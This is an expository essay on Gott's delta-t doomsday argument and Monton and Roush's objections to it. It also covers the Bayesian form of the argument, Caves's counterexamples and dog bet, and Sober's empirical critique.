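# Monton and Roush's critique of Gott's doomsday argument

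## How Gott predicts a lifetime from an age

Gott's doomsday argument uses probability to forecast how long the human race will last, based only on how long it has existed so far. J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, published it in *Nature* in 1993 as one application of a general method, the delta-t argument, which he has also applied to plays, governments and famous buildings. The method rests on the Copernican principle, which says that without evidence to the contrary, we should not suppose that we observe from a special place. Cosmologists generalised this principle from Copernicus's removal of the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Gott extends it to the time at which we observe.

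In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), the philosophers Bradley Monton and Sherri Roush raised four objections. By 2005 Monton had come to think Gott was mostly right, and in 2006 he and the philosopher Brian Kierland defended the core of the argument in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. The dispute is over how far someone can predict how long a thing will last from its age alone.

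### The Berlin Wall and the rule

The idea goes back to 1969, when Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, on a summer holiday and wondered how long it would stand. As he recounts in *A grim reckoning* (Gott 1997), he had no special knowledge of East-West relations to go on. But he was there because he happened to be on holiday, not to see the wall go up or come down, so he took his visit to fall at a random moment in the wall's existence.

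If the wall's existence is divided into four equal quarters, a random visit has an even chance of falling in the middle two. At the start of that middle half, one quarter of the wall's life is over and three remain, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, its future is a third as long as its past. The wall was eight years old when Gott visited, so he told a friend that it had even odds of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down in November 1989, twenty years after his visit. One correct even-odds prediction is weak evidence for the method, since a coin toss would be right as often, but the success prompted Gott to work out the logic.

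Write t_past for the time a thing has already lasted, t_future for the time it has left, and t_total for the sum. Let r = t_past / t_total, the fraction of the lifetime that is over at the moment of observation. If nothing is special about that moment, Gott takes r to be uniform between 0 and 1: it is as likely to fall in one stretch of that range as in any other stretch of the same length. In the 1993 paper he replaced the middle half with the middle 95 per cent, the more usual scientific standard. So with probability 0.95,

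0.025 < r < 0.975

Since 0.025 is 1/40 and 0.975 is 39/40, this is the same as

1/40 < t_past / (t_past + t_future) < 39/40

Turning the fractions upside down reverses the inequalities:

40/39 < 1 + t_future / t_past < 40

Subtracting 1 throughout and multiplying by t_past then gives Gott's prediction:

t_past / 39 < t_future < 39 t_past

Nothing hangs on the figure of 95 per cent. Monton and Kierland give the general formula, on which the probability that t_future lies between *a* and *b* times t_past is 1/(*a* + 1) − 1/(*b* + 1). Letting *b* grow without limit, and writing Y for *a*, produces the compact form of Gott's rule:

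P(t_future ≥ Y t_past) = 1/(1 + Y)

The easiest case to interpret is Y = 1, where the chance that a thing will last at least as long again as it already has is one half. *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a Crooked Timber blog post hostile to the rule, singles out this case. Other values of Y give the rest of the distribution.

| Y | Probability of lasting at least Y times the present age | Berlin Wall in 1969 (8 years old) | Human race (200,000 years old) |
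|---|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | 97.5% | 2½ months | 5,100 years |
| 1/3 | 75% | 2⅔ years | 67,000 years |
| 1 | 50% | 8 years | 200,000 years |
| 3 | 25% | 24 years | 600,000 years |
| 39 | 2.5% | 312 years | 7.8 million years |

### The forecast for the human race

Gott puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at about 200,000 years. His rule then gives a 95 per cent chance that the species will last at least another 5,100 years but less than another 7.8 million. The upper limit is about 1,500 times the lower, and it is the more significant of the two, because the rule gives humanity only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of lasting another billion years.

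Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, supports his prediction with the lifetimes of other species. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years and the Neanderthals 300,000, and mammal species average 2 million. If one ignores our age and treats humanity as a random mammal species, the 95 per cent range for its future runs from 50,000 to 7.4 million years. The upper end of this range is close to that of Gott's age-based prediction, which he calls sobering. But the lower ends differ by a factor of ten, and the lower end matters most to anyone worried about the next few thousand years.

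Because the population has grown, a randomly chosen human is more likely to live late in the species' history than a randomly chosen year is to fall there. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, therefore applies the rule to births rather than years. With some 60 billion humans born so far, the rule gives a 95 per cent chance that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more will be born. Turning births into years requires a guess about future population. If it levels out at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, there will be 150 million births a year, or 180 billion in 1,200 years. That is three times the number so far, so the rule gives a 75 per cent chance that humanity ends within 1,200 years. When applied to years instead of births, it gives a chance of about 0.6 per cent.

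The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but the assumptions differ. One can treat the present as a random moment in human history or oneself as a random human being, and these are not equivalent when the population is growing. Gott has used both assumptions, counting years for his forecast of 5,100 to 7.8 million years and people when he argues that we will probably not colonise the Galaxy. He reasons that colonising all of it would multiply the population by about a billion, which would place anyone alive today in the first billionth of all humans. He therefore puts the chance of this happening at about one in a billion. He also concludes that humanity should establish a self-supporting colony on Mars while it still has a space programme.

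### The argument in Bayesian form

The derivation has a gap. The assumption that r is uniform applies to an observer who has not yet learned the thing's age. Whatever the total duration, a random visit falls in the middle 95 per cent of it 95 per cent of the time. A forecast requires the probabilities of the various total durations for someone who does know the age. The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), objects that nothing in probability theory justifies inferring these probabilities from the uniformity of r, and he credits the point to a letter that P. Buch wrote to *Nature*.

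Gott's field tests do not establish how confident to be about an individual case, such as one leader's time in office, given how long that leader has served. For one test, he looked up the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his *Nature* paper appeared. In his 2007 paper, he reported that the 95 per cent limits were right in 295 cases and wrong in 17, with one undecided. That is an impressive match to 95 per cent, but it is a success rate for a whole group observed on one arbitrary date, when one would expect only about a twentieth of the leaders to be in the first or last fortieth of their time in office.

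Bayes's theorem supplies the missing step. A person starts with a prior, the probabilities they give to competing hypotheses before considering some piece of evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probabilities the person should hold after considering the evidence. This way of revising beliefs is called conditionalization, because the new probabilities equal the old ones conditional on what the person has learned.

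Gott illustrates it with two urns, an example he adapts from the philosopher John Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random, so the prior odds are even, and you draw ball number 7. The likelihood of that draw is 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000 from the large one, so the posterior odds are 100 to 1 that you picked the small urn. The prior matters as much as the draw. If you had begun with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the large urn, the same ball would have left you favouring it by 10 to 1.

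For a lifetime, the hypotheses are the possible total durations, T. An observer at a random moment is equally likely to find any age between 0 and T, so the likelihood of the observed age is proportional to 1/T, or zero if T is shorter than that age. A long total duration corresponds to the large urn. Gott takes his prior from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who proposed a prior proportional to 1/T for a positive quantity of unknown size with no upper bound. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benétreau-Dupin 2014) explains that this prior gives equal probability to equal logarithmic intervals. A duration between 10 and 100 years is as probable as one between 100 and 1,000, or between 1 million and 10 million. Because there are infinitely many such intervals, the probabilities cannot add up to 1, and statisticians call such a prior improper.

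The posterior is better behaved. Prior times likelihood is 1/T × 1/T, so the posterior is proportional to 1/T² for every T from t_past upwards. The area under 1/T² from t_past to infinity is 1/t_past, which is finite, and multiplying by t_past makes the total 1. The posterior density is then t_past/T², and the probability that the total duration is at least (1 + Y) times the present age is

t_past × 1/[(1 + Y) t_past] = 1/(1 + Y)

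Jeffreys had already reached Gott's rule using an example about trams. A traveller in a strange town boards the first tram he sees, which is number 100, and tries to estimate how many trams the town has, given that they are numbered from 1 upwards. On Jeffreys's prior, there is a 50 per cent chance that the town has 200 or more trams and a 10 per cent chance that it has 1,000 or more. The traveller would get the same figures by assuming he was on a random tram, since he would then have a 50 per cent chance of being in the first half of the fleet and a 10 per cent chance of being in the first tenth.

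So the Copernican argument about random visits matches a Bayesian argument that uses Jeffreys's prior, and the numbers depend on that choice. With a flat prior, which treats every year of possible duration alike, the posterior would be proportional to 1/T. The area under it would be infinite, so it would give no forecast. Benétreau-Dupin considers priors that fall off faster than Jeffreys's, as 1/T raised to a power greater than 1. If the power is 2, the chance that a thing will last at least as long again drops from a half to a quarter. Gott's critics and defenders still argue about whether Jeffreys's prior deserves its privileged place.

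### Carter and Leslie's doomsday argument

Gott's argument is one of two called the doomsday argument. The physicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the other but did not publish on it, and Leslie published it in 1989. Writers sometimes treat the two as one. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, credits a single argument to Carter, Leslie, Gott and the physicist Holger Nielsen. Both arguments hold that one should expect one's position in human history to be fairly ordinary, but they treat the prior differently.

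Leslie lets people start from their own prior probabilities. In an example of Bostrom's, you consider only two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. On the evidence about wars, asteroids and so on, you give the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent. You then take into account that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. That birth rank is a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion, just as ball number 7 is more likely to come from the small urn, so the probability of the smaller total rises to about 98 per cent. Someone who had started at one in a million would end at about one in a thousand. Birth rank always favours the hypothesis with fewer humans, though the size of the change depends on the prior. Leslie stresses that this is a shift in probability, and that a person who begins confident enough of a long future may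 stay fairly confident of it.

Gott has everyone start from the prior 1/T rather than a personal one, so everyone who accepts his figure for the age of the species arrives at the same forecast. He agrees with Leslie and Carter that a person with a subjective prior about humanity's prospects would become more pessimistic after taking humanity's age into account. But such priors vary from person to person, and he thinks that without data on the lifetimes of other intelligent species they are only speculation. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* (2003), calls the two arguments "Gott's Line" and "Leslie's Wedge".

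Gott's argument can make people more optimistic about how long their species will last. Monton and Kierland imagine people who see almost no hope of intelligent life lasting more than a million years. Leslie's reasoning could only make these people more pessimistic. If they adopted Gott's rule, however, they would have to become a little more optimistic, because it gives a 200,000-year-old species a one-in-five chance of lasting a million years in total.

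In their November 2001 preprint, Monton and Roush focus on Gott's argument. They argue that its predictions are weaker than they look, that Gott has no right to assume that the human race will end, that certain versions of the argument conflict with conditionalization, and that the argument refutes itself.

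## Monton and Roush's four objections

The abstract of Monton and Roush's preprint gives each objection only a clause, so any fuller version is a reconstruction. The first two can be reconstructed almost directly from Gott's formula, but the third and fourth require more guesswork about what Monton and Roush meant.

### How weak the forecast is

A "doomsday argument" sounds like a warning of something close at hand. To see what Gott's rule gives for the near future, take the chance that a thing ends within the next x years, which is 1 minus the chance that it survives them:

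P(t_future < x) = x / (t_past + x)

By Gott's reasoning, a 200,000-year-old species has a 100/200,100 chance, or about 1 in 2,000, of going extinct in the next 100 years, and about a 1 in 200 chance in the next thousand. Gott leaves 2.5 per cent at each end of his range, but someone who cared only about early extinction could put the whole 5 per cent at the lower end and be 95 per cent confident that humanity has at least another 10,500 years. The argument should therefore reassure anyone who already feared a nuclear war this century.

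The range is also so wide that the prediction is unlikely to be wrong. When his paper appeared in 1993, Gott was 46.3 years old, and the rule gave him a 95 per cent chance of living at least another 1.2 years but less than another 1,806. He has passed the lower limit and will not reach the upper one, so the prediction will prove correct, but it gave little information about his life expectancy. Gott does not consider the width a fault. He compares the rule to an X-ray telescope that can place a source only within a one-degree square. If a better telescope later finds the source in a smaller square inside the first, the first reading was still right. This is a fair defence of the rule's accuracy, but the objection is that the prediction is weak, and a weak prediction can be accurate because it excludes very little.

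The rule also forecasts something slightly different from survival, because Gott counts a thing as over when it stops existing or when no one is left to observe it, whichever comes first. His forecast for Stonehenge is therefore partly about the people who might look at it. If the stones stood for a million years after the last visitor, that would not count against his forecast.

The objection is much weaker if one counts births instead of years. At the 150 million births a year in Bostrom's example, the next century would add 15 billion people to the 60 billion born so far. The chance that human births end before then is 15/75, or 1 in 5, which is 400 times the chance calculated from years and would be alarming if one believed it.

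### A future without an end

Gott's derivation divides a thing's age by its total duration. A thing that never ends has no total duration, so the derivation assumes that the human race will end. Monton and Roush dispute this assumption.

The Bayesian form of the argument makes the same assumption through its prior, since Jeffreys's 1/T gives weight only to finite durations. Benetréau-Dupin shows how much the prior contributes by replacing the uniform assumption with one that places us very near the beginning of human history, as we would be if the future were enormously long. Someone who then learns their birth rank still gets a finite forecast.

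Suppose instead that a person gives some probability p to an endless future and trusts Gott's rule if the future is finite. There are now two ways for humanity to outlast Gott's upper limit of 7.8 million years. It may never end, with probability p, or it may end but fall in the top 2.5 per cent of the finite cases. The total is

p + 0.025(1 − p)

If p, the probability of an endless future, is 0.2, the probability of passing Gott's upper limit is 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22, almost nine times the 0.025 he allows. The probability of ending before the lower limit falls only from 0.025 to 0.02, so the error is almost entirely at the upper limit. Even a p of 0.026 is enough to double the probability of passing that limit. Once p is above 0.025, no finite upper limit can have only a 0.025 probability of being passed, because the probability of an endless future is already greater than that.

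Gott's reply uses the musical *Cats*, which was advertised as "Now and Forever" and had been running for 3,885 days when his paper appeared. If *Cats* ran forever, he argues, nearly everyone who ever saw it would live more than a trillion years from now and would find the show almost as old as the universe. The audience of 1993, who found it vastly younger than the universe, would then have been very special members of that endless audience, so *Cats* was probably not going to last forever. The same reasoning would reduce p for the human race to zero.

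This reasoning works against a very long but finite run. If *Cats* ran for a trillion years with the same attendance every year, the chance that a random audience member saw it in its first eleven years would be about 1 in 100 billion. A person who accepts the Copernican principle should take seeing it that early as strong evidence against such a run.

In *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds*, Eastmond accepts the uniform assumption for a finite human race but points out that one cannot spread a uniform probability over infinitely many positions. Each position would have to get probability zero, and the zeros would not add up to 1, as they must because the observer is in one of the positions. Eastmond illustrates the problem with a remark Einstein reportedly made to his students. Einstein said that because life is finite and time is infinite, the probability that he was alive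 today was zero, and yet he was alive. Leslie and Bostrom suggested to Eastmond that each position might have an infinitesimal probability instead, but he rejected this because human beings come in whole numbers and do not form a continuous set.

Gott's comparison with the age of the universe avoids any explicit division by infinity. But his conclusion still depends on moving from "almost none of the endless audience sees the show this young" to "I would almost certainly not have seen it this young". That step again assumes a uniform distribution, and none exists over an endless audience.

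The step also proves too much. If the likelihood of our present date is zero on the hypothesis of an endless future, then Bayes's theorem reduces the probability of that hypothesis to zero for any prior below 1. Knowing the present date would then force a cosmologist to disregard even excellent evidence that civilisation could and would go on forever. If the future were endless, people at every date could reason the same way about their own date, and all of them would be wrong.

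The *Cats* reply therefore works against absurdly long finite futures, but against an endless one it assumes what is in dispute, that one can reason as a random observer when there are infinitely many observers. Eastmond instead applies the reasoning to the moments of a single conscious life and concludes that an infinite conscious life is impossible in principle. That is a strong claim about the world to draw from a difficulty in assigning probabilities, and the way they are assigned could just as easily be at fault.

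How much the objection matters depends on p. Someone who thinks that physics rules out an endless future can set p at zero and keep Gott's range unchanged. But this relies on physics, and Gott's forecast was appealing because it required only an age.

### Reading the clock twice

The third charge is that "certain versions" of the argument are incompatible with conditionalization. The abstract does not say which, but Benétreau-Dupin gives a clue when he cites Monton and Roush for the point that the version based on birth rank does not violate the reflection principle, which follows from conditionalization. According to this principle, if you are certain that you will later give some claim a particular probability, you should give it that probability now. For example, someone who is sure that by tomorrow they will think rain 70 per cent likely should think it 70 per cent likely today.

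The most natural explanation for exempting birth rank is that it never changes, whereas an age grows every day. Suppose you use Gott's rule today, when humanity is about 200,000 years old, to find the chance that it will reach 400,000. You get one half. You know that anyone who uses the rule in a thousand years will start from an age of 201,000 and get a slightly higher figure, so reflection seems to require you to adopt that figure now. On this reconstruction, the version based on years makes people change their estimates in a way they could have predicted.

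Monton and Kierland later tested this worry with an example. A visitor to a park of geysers knows nothing about how long geysers last, but a stopwatch beside each one shows how long it has been shooting. He finds a geyser that is 10 minutes old and sees that it is still going at 20 minutes. He could apply Gott's rule again using the new age, or he could conditionalize his earlier probabilities on the geyser's having survived to 20 minutes. The worry would be justified if the two methods gave different results.

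At 20 minutes, the rule gives a 95 per cent chance that the geyser will last between 20/39 of a minute and 780 minutes more. Counting from when it started, it will stop between about minute 20½ and minute 800. At 10 minutes, the same outcome means a future of between about 1.05 and 79 times the present age, and the general formula gives

1/2.05 − 1/80 = 0.4875 − 0.0125 = 0.475

The other possible outcomes fill in the rest of the distribution.

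| When the geyser stops | Probability at minute 10 | Probability at minute 20, if still shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Before minute 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Between minutes 20 and 20½ | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Between minutes 20½ and 800 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| After minute 800 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |

When the visitor learns that the geyser has survived to minute 20, he strikes out the first row, which held half the probability. The ratios between the other rows must stay the same, so each probability doubles, and 0.475 becomes 0.95. He gets the same result if he applies the rule from scratch.

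Nothing depends on the numbers. At age t, the rule gives a thing a chance of t/s of reaching a total age of s. To conditionalize on its having reached some age u in between, divide by the chance of getting that far, which is t/u:

(t/s) ÷ (t/u) = u/s

The result is the rule applied at age u.

The calculation also answers the worry about reflection. At minute 10 the visitor is not certain that he will later give the outcome a probability of 0.95, because he thinks there is an even chance that the geyser will stop first, which would make the probability zero. His present figure, 0.475, is the average of the two. The same reasoning applies to the human race, even though nobody would be left to assign the probability of zero. People will have the higher figure in a thousand years only if humans still exist then, and today's forecaster is not certain that they will.

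Monton and Kierland therefore successfully defend the version of Gott's rule in which an observer comes across a thing once, at a random moment, starts with Jeffreys's prior, and afterwards treats the thing's continued survival as ordinary evidence. Several other uses of the rule still face problems.

One mistake is to treat every look at the clock as a new random visit. The visitor's posterior at minute 10 is proportional to 1/T². If he multiplied it by another factor of 1/T at minute 20, as though he had arrived at random again, he would get 1/T³, and the chance of the geyser lasting as long again would fall from a half to a quarter. But he had been waiting there since minute 10 and had learned only that the geyser had not stopped, so the Copernican assumption about his arrival can enter the calculation only once.

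The rule also fails for someone who already knows that the thing will survive until the second look. Suppose a ranger had guaranteed at minute 10 that the geyser would reach minute 20. The visitor would learn nothing new when it did, and so should already have held the rule's minute-20 probabilities at minute 10. Applying the rule at both times would then violate reflection in the way described above.

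The original delta-t argument, which does not specify Jeffreys's prior or any other, can conflict with conditionalization even on the first reading of the clock. Caves (2008) considers a phenomenon whose total duration is known in advance. Suppose it is 100 minutes. A random visitor who has not seen the clock is right to think there is an even chance that the phenomenon is in the first half of its life. Once he reads 10 minutes on the clock, conditionalization makes him certain that 90 minutes remain, while the delta-t argument would give an even chance that fewer than 10 do.

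It is also inconsistent to accept both the forecast from years and the forecast from births, because they differ so widely about the next 1,200 years. Someone who knows both the age of the species and their own birth rank has to conditionalize on both, and can assign only one probability to the same event. A person can consistently use the rule for years or the rule for births, but can't switch between them depending on the question, as Gott does.

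### The rule applied to itself

The joke that the rule should apply to itself is almost as old as Gott's paper. *The Copernican Principle* (1993), a repost of an item from the American Physical Society's *What's New* digest, carries the heading "Hurry! Make use of the 'Copernican principle' while it lasts". The message is dated 5 June 1993, nine days after the paper came out. Applied to the argument on that date, the rule would have predicted with 97.5 per cent confidence that it would last at most another 351 days, yet people were still debating it decades later. This failure is only weak evidence against the rule, since the newsletter was discussing the argument because it was new. Gott warns against using the rule at a wedding for the same reason, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin.

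P. T. Landsberg and J. N. Dewynne made a more serious case in an October 1997 letter to *Nature*, arguing that the doomsday argument leads to a paradox when applied to its own lifetime. Their letter looks like a forerunner of Monton and Roush's fourth objection, that Gott's argument is self-refuting.

In 2001 Gott's argument was eight years old, the same age as the Berlin Wall when he visited it. His rule therefore gives the argument the same 95 per cent chance of lasting between about 2½ months and 312 more years. Its chance of lasting another 5,100 years, Gott's lower limit for the human race, is about 1 in 640. If the rule is right, the argument will almost certainly be gone long before most of the period its forecasts cover.

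Getting from there to self-refutation requires the further premise that an argument ends when someone shows it to be wrong. Gott's rule would then give a probability of at least 97.5 per cent that someone will show his argument to be wrong by 2313, and if someone will, it is wrong now. The second objection strengthens the charge. Because the rule allows no chance that anything will last forever, the argument would be certain to be refuted eventually, and therefore certain to be wrong. This is the most damaging reconstruction of the charge, and perhaps the only one that justifies the term "self-refuting".

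But the premise is false, because soundness has no starting date. If Gott's reasoning is sound, it was sound before he thought of it, so we can't use the year 1993 to estimate how long it will remain so. Only people's belief in an argument, or their interest in it, has an age and can be in the middle of its career. That belief can differ from the argument's soundness for a long time. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, but hardly anyone accepted this until Copernicus, and Ptolemy's Earth-centred system prevailed for well over a thousand years.

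At most, the rule could forecast how long people will go on using or discussing the argument. It gives a probability of 0.975 that they will give it up within 312 years. They might do so because someone has correctly refuted it, but they might instead get bored, lose the records or die out. If f is the probability that a correct refutation is the reason, given that they abandon the argument in that time, then the probability that it is unsound and abandoned for that reason is 0.975 × f. When f is 0.1, this is a little under 10 per cent, which is not a problem for a controversial argument. The rule gives no value for f, and only a value near 1 would be a problem.

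Even that problem would not be a contradiction. Someone who trusted the rule would have to conclude that it was very probably wrong, and so could not reasonably keep trusting it. That would be a good reason to drop the rule, but it would not show that the rule implies its own falsehood, because an improbable claim can still be true.

The calculation also depends on when the argument began. Gott had the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, which would make it 32 years old in 2001 and give it up to another 1,248 years. If it began when Jeffreys published the tram problem in 1939, the upper limit is more than 2,400 years. We don't need to choose between these dates to judge the argument, because we can check its steps, and Gott means his rule for cases where age is the best evidence we have.

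## When other evidence should override the rule

Another common-sense complaint about Gott's rule is that it leaves out what we already know about the thing whose future we are predicting. Monton and Roush do not list this among the four objections in their abstract, but Caves and Sober both press it. Caves objects that Gott applies a single statistical rule to everything, whatever else is known about the case. He tests the rule as he tells his students to test a homework solution, by trying it on cases where the answer is already known.

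### A birthday party and a timer

In one of Caves's cases, you knock at the wrong house and interrupt a woman's 50th birthday party. Gott's rule gives her a 95 per cent chance of living between 1.28 and 1,950 more years. She will almost certainly die within that range, but the rule also gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150, an age that no human being is known to have reached.

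In another case, terrorists lock you in a room. They tell you that they will start a timer at some point in the next 24 hours, and that poison gas will fill the room once it has run for 30 minutes. They drug you, and when you wake the timer has been running for 20 minutes. You know that the gas will come in exactly ten minutes, but by Gott's rule you can only be 95 per cent confident that it will come between 30.8 seconds and 13 hours from now, with a two in three chance that you have at least ten minutes left.

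As with Caves's 100-minute phenomenon, the forecast fails because it leaves out a total duration that you already knew.

### The limits Gott accepts

Monton and Kierland think Caves is uncharitable in reading Gott's rule as overriding all other knowledge, since such a rule would be obviously wrong. They point out that Gott restricts the rule himself. When Monton endorsed the rule in 2005, he too added the proviso "in the absence of other information".

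Gott accepts, for example, that his rule does not apply to radioactive decay at a known rate. Caves imagines an excited atom with an average lifetime of 20 minutes that has already lasted 15. The rule gives it a one in five chance of lasting at least another hour. But the atom's chance of decaying in any given minute does not depend on how long it has been excited, so its chance of lasting another hour is only about 5 per cent.

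In his *New Scientist* article, Gott says you can predict your lifetime better from statistics on people who have died than from his rule. He also says the rule should not be used at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, or to predict the future of the universe, since intelligent observers appeared only long after the universe began.

Monton and Kierland show that the wedding forecast has more than one problem. Suppose you happen to meet a couple who married a minute ago. Although you did not come to see the marriage begin, the rule would still absurdly give an even chance that it will end within the next minute. You know too much about marriages to believe that. Gott does not always respect the restriction against using the rule when you have such knowledge. In the same article, he invites readers to forecast how long their current relationship will last.

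Gott's general answer is that better information sharpens a forecast without showing that the rough one was wrong. He compares this to coarse and sharp X-ray telescopes, and illustrates it with Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when Gott's *Nature* paper appeared.

| Basis of the forecast | 95 per cent range for Clinton's remaining time in office |
|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 3 to 4,953 days |
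| How long earlier presidents served | 72 to 4,295 days |
| Constitutional rules, with the chances of re-election, death, resignation and so on | 226 to 2,796 days |

Clinton left 2,795 days later, so all three ranges were right, the last by a single day. But Gott's rule also gave Clinton a 64 per cent chance (226/353) of leaving office within 226 days. The constitutional forecast put that chance at only 2.5 per cent, if it leaves 2.5 per cent at each end as Gott's ranges do. Anyone planning for the next year of American politics would have had to choose between the two forecasts. The telescope comparison works for the outer limits, but it hides how much the forecasts disagree inside them.

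### The dog bet

Caves wanted to find out whether Gott believed his own probabilities. In late 1999 he emailed his department to ask about pet dogs, and he put a notarised list of 24 in his personnel file. Gott's rule gives every dog an even chance of reaching twice its present age. Caves picked the six dogs older than ten and, for each one, offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age. He gave Gott 2-to-1 odds, so Gott would win $2,000 for each dog that did.

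The offer was very good for Gott if his probabilities were right. Each bet was worth an average of $500 to him, or $3,000 for all six. Caves first gave the total as $6,000 and corrected it in 2008. Gott would have lost money overall only if at least five of the six dogs failed to double their age. The probability of that is 7/64, or about 11 per cent, if the dogs' fates are independent.

Gott turned the offer down. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes him as saying "I don't do bets", and reports that he thought this one was biased against his theory. Caves took the refusal as an admission that the rule is not universal. When Caves checked with the owners in 2008, all six dogs had died. Each had been more than ten years old at the time of the offer, less than nine years earlier, so none had lived to twice that age. By Gott's rule, the chance of this was 1 in 64.

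Gott defends the rule by arguing that dogs picked for being old are special by definition. He says it should work for a dog picked at random from the list, or for all 24 together. In April 2000 every dog was still alive and had passed its lower limit, and only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any chance of outliving their upper limits. He therefore expected his 95 per cent ranges to be right for at least 22 of the 24.

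Gott was probably right about that. But he also says the rule should work for your own dog, since your dog is unlikely to be special. If you know your dog is 12, it belongs to the group he has just excluded, and you can't use the rule without knowing an age.

### Why a good record is not enough

Gott's other tests, like the one on world leaders, also use whole groups. By 2007, 40 of the 44 shows running in New York on the day his 1993 paper was published had closed, all within his 95 per cent limits. The other four had passed their lower limits. *Marisol*, then 7 days old, ran for another 10 days, while *Cats* ran for another 2,663.

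Sober considers such tests weak. He compares checking a wide range to testing whether a coin is fair by seeing whether 100 tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads. A referee of his paper ran a stricter test on the 38 shows that had closed by the start of 2002. The referee divided each run into twentieths and counted how many shows were in each twentieth when Gott observed them. If he observed them at random moments, there should be about two shows in every twentieth. The counts ranged from none to four, with 20 shows in the first half of their runs and 18 in the second. So the Copernican assumption did well for Broadway across the whole length of the runs, not just at the outer limits.

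Statisticians can learn a good deal from a sample like this. Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007) compares the problem to one in labour economics, where researchers estimate how long spells of unemployment last from how long currently unemployed people have been out of work. The calculation is difficult and requires assumptions about how often new spells, or new shows, begin. But it uses many ages to estimate how long such things usually last, whereas Gott makes each forecast from a single age.

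Caves's 2008 paper explains why these individual forecasts are not justified even if Gott's 95 per cent range is right for exactly 95 per cent of a sample. Suppose every dog in a town lives for exactly 12 years and there are equal numbers of dogs of every age. The range fails for dogs in the first fortieth of their lives (3.6 months), which will outlive its upper limit, and for dogs in the last fortieth, which will die before they reach its lower limit. It is right for all the others, which make up exactly 95 per cent of the town's dogs.

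Yet 95 per cent is the wrong probability for every dog whose age you know, because it is an average over dogs of all ages. The range is certain to be right for a dog of six and wrong for a dog of 11 years and 10 months.

Gott calculated from population and mortality tables that his range should be right for 96 per cent of the people alive in 1993. He also noted that it does best for the middle-aged and worse for the very young and the very old. Variation in real lifetimes blurs this pattern but doesn't remove it. Gott presents the overall figure as a success, and it is one for a person of unknown age. But anyone who applies the rule to a particular person has to know that person's age, and so knows whether to expect the rule to do well or badly.

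Caves makes the same point with the example of a baseball crowd. A fan who announced that half the people in the stadium were in the first half of their lives would bore everyone. If he told the parents of a month-old baby that it had a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the next day's game, the parents would probably call security.

### Does risk fall with age?

To predict how much longer something of a known age will last, you need to know how likely it is to end at its present age and at each later age. Gott's rule implies that the chance of ending in the coming year is roughly 1 divided by the present age in years. Something that has lasted 100 years has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in the next year, and if it reaches 200 years, that chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

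In his first paper, Caves compares this with other assumptions about the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. He supposes that an established journal faces dangers on the scale of a human lifetime, and sets this at 60 years. If its age makes no difference, its risk of closing is about 1 in 60 every year. But a long record might also be a sign of staying power, so Caves allows the risk to fall with age:

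λ(T) = (1/T) × (T/τ)^β

Here λ(T) is the yearly risk at age T, τ is the 60-year time scale, and β controls how much that time scale matters. Setting β to 0 gives Gott's rule, and setting it to 1 gives a constant risk. Caves also tries 0.5.

| *Nature* publishes for at least | Gott's rule (β = 0) | Risk falls more slowly (β = ½) | Constant risk (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 more years | 50% | 30.5% | 12.9% |
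| 492 more years | 20% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| 1,107 more years | 10% | 0.2% | about 1 in 100 million |

Caves does not insist on any of these numbers, and the 60 years is only a rough guess. But even a rough time scale greatly changes the chance of a very long future. He concludes that Gott's rule is the best bet only when you can't identify any time scale. He thinks we usually can for human institutions, because people retire, tastes change and owners sell up.

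Sober thinks only observation can settle how risk changes with age. Older animals generally have less time left than younger ones, whereas Gott's rule implies that older species will probably last longer. The biologist Leigh Van Valen argued in 1973 that neither pattern holds for genera and families, because within a given part of the tree of life, an old group is as likely to die out as a young one. He suggested that species evolve just fast enough to keep up with their changing surroundings, so they become neither safer nor more vulnerable. Sober concedes that this evidence concerns genera and families rather than species, but he thinks it shows that nobody can work out a law of extinction by reasoning alone.

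Sober also argues that Gott's starting point, the claim that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life, is itself an empirical claim with testable consequences. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969. If Gott's rule holds for such regimes, one in forty of those that reach 50 should last more than another 1,950 years. Sober expects that far fewer do.

Sober is surely right about the regimes, but this does not show that Gott visited at a special time. In the town whose dogs live 12 years, a random visitor meets each dog at a random point in its life, yet forecasts based on the dogs' ages still fail. Sober's evidence counts against the step from visiting at a random moment to making a forecast once the age is known, the step Caves attacks.

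Sober says that most biologists who lacked data would tell you to go out and get some. Monton and Kierland reply that this doesn't help much when data are hard to get, and that even when they are easy to get, one may use Gott's rule in the meantime. They return to the visitor in their geyser park, who would be amazed if a geyser that had been going for millions of years stopped in front of him, but hardly surprised if one that had started seconds earlier stopped. On Sober's view, he should be equally unsurprised by both.

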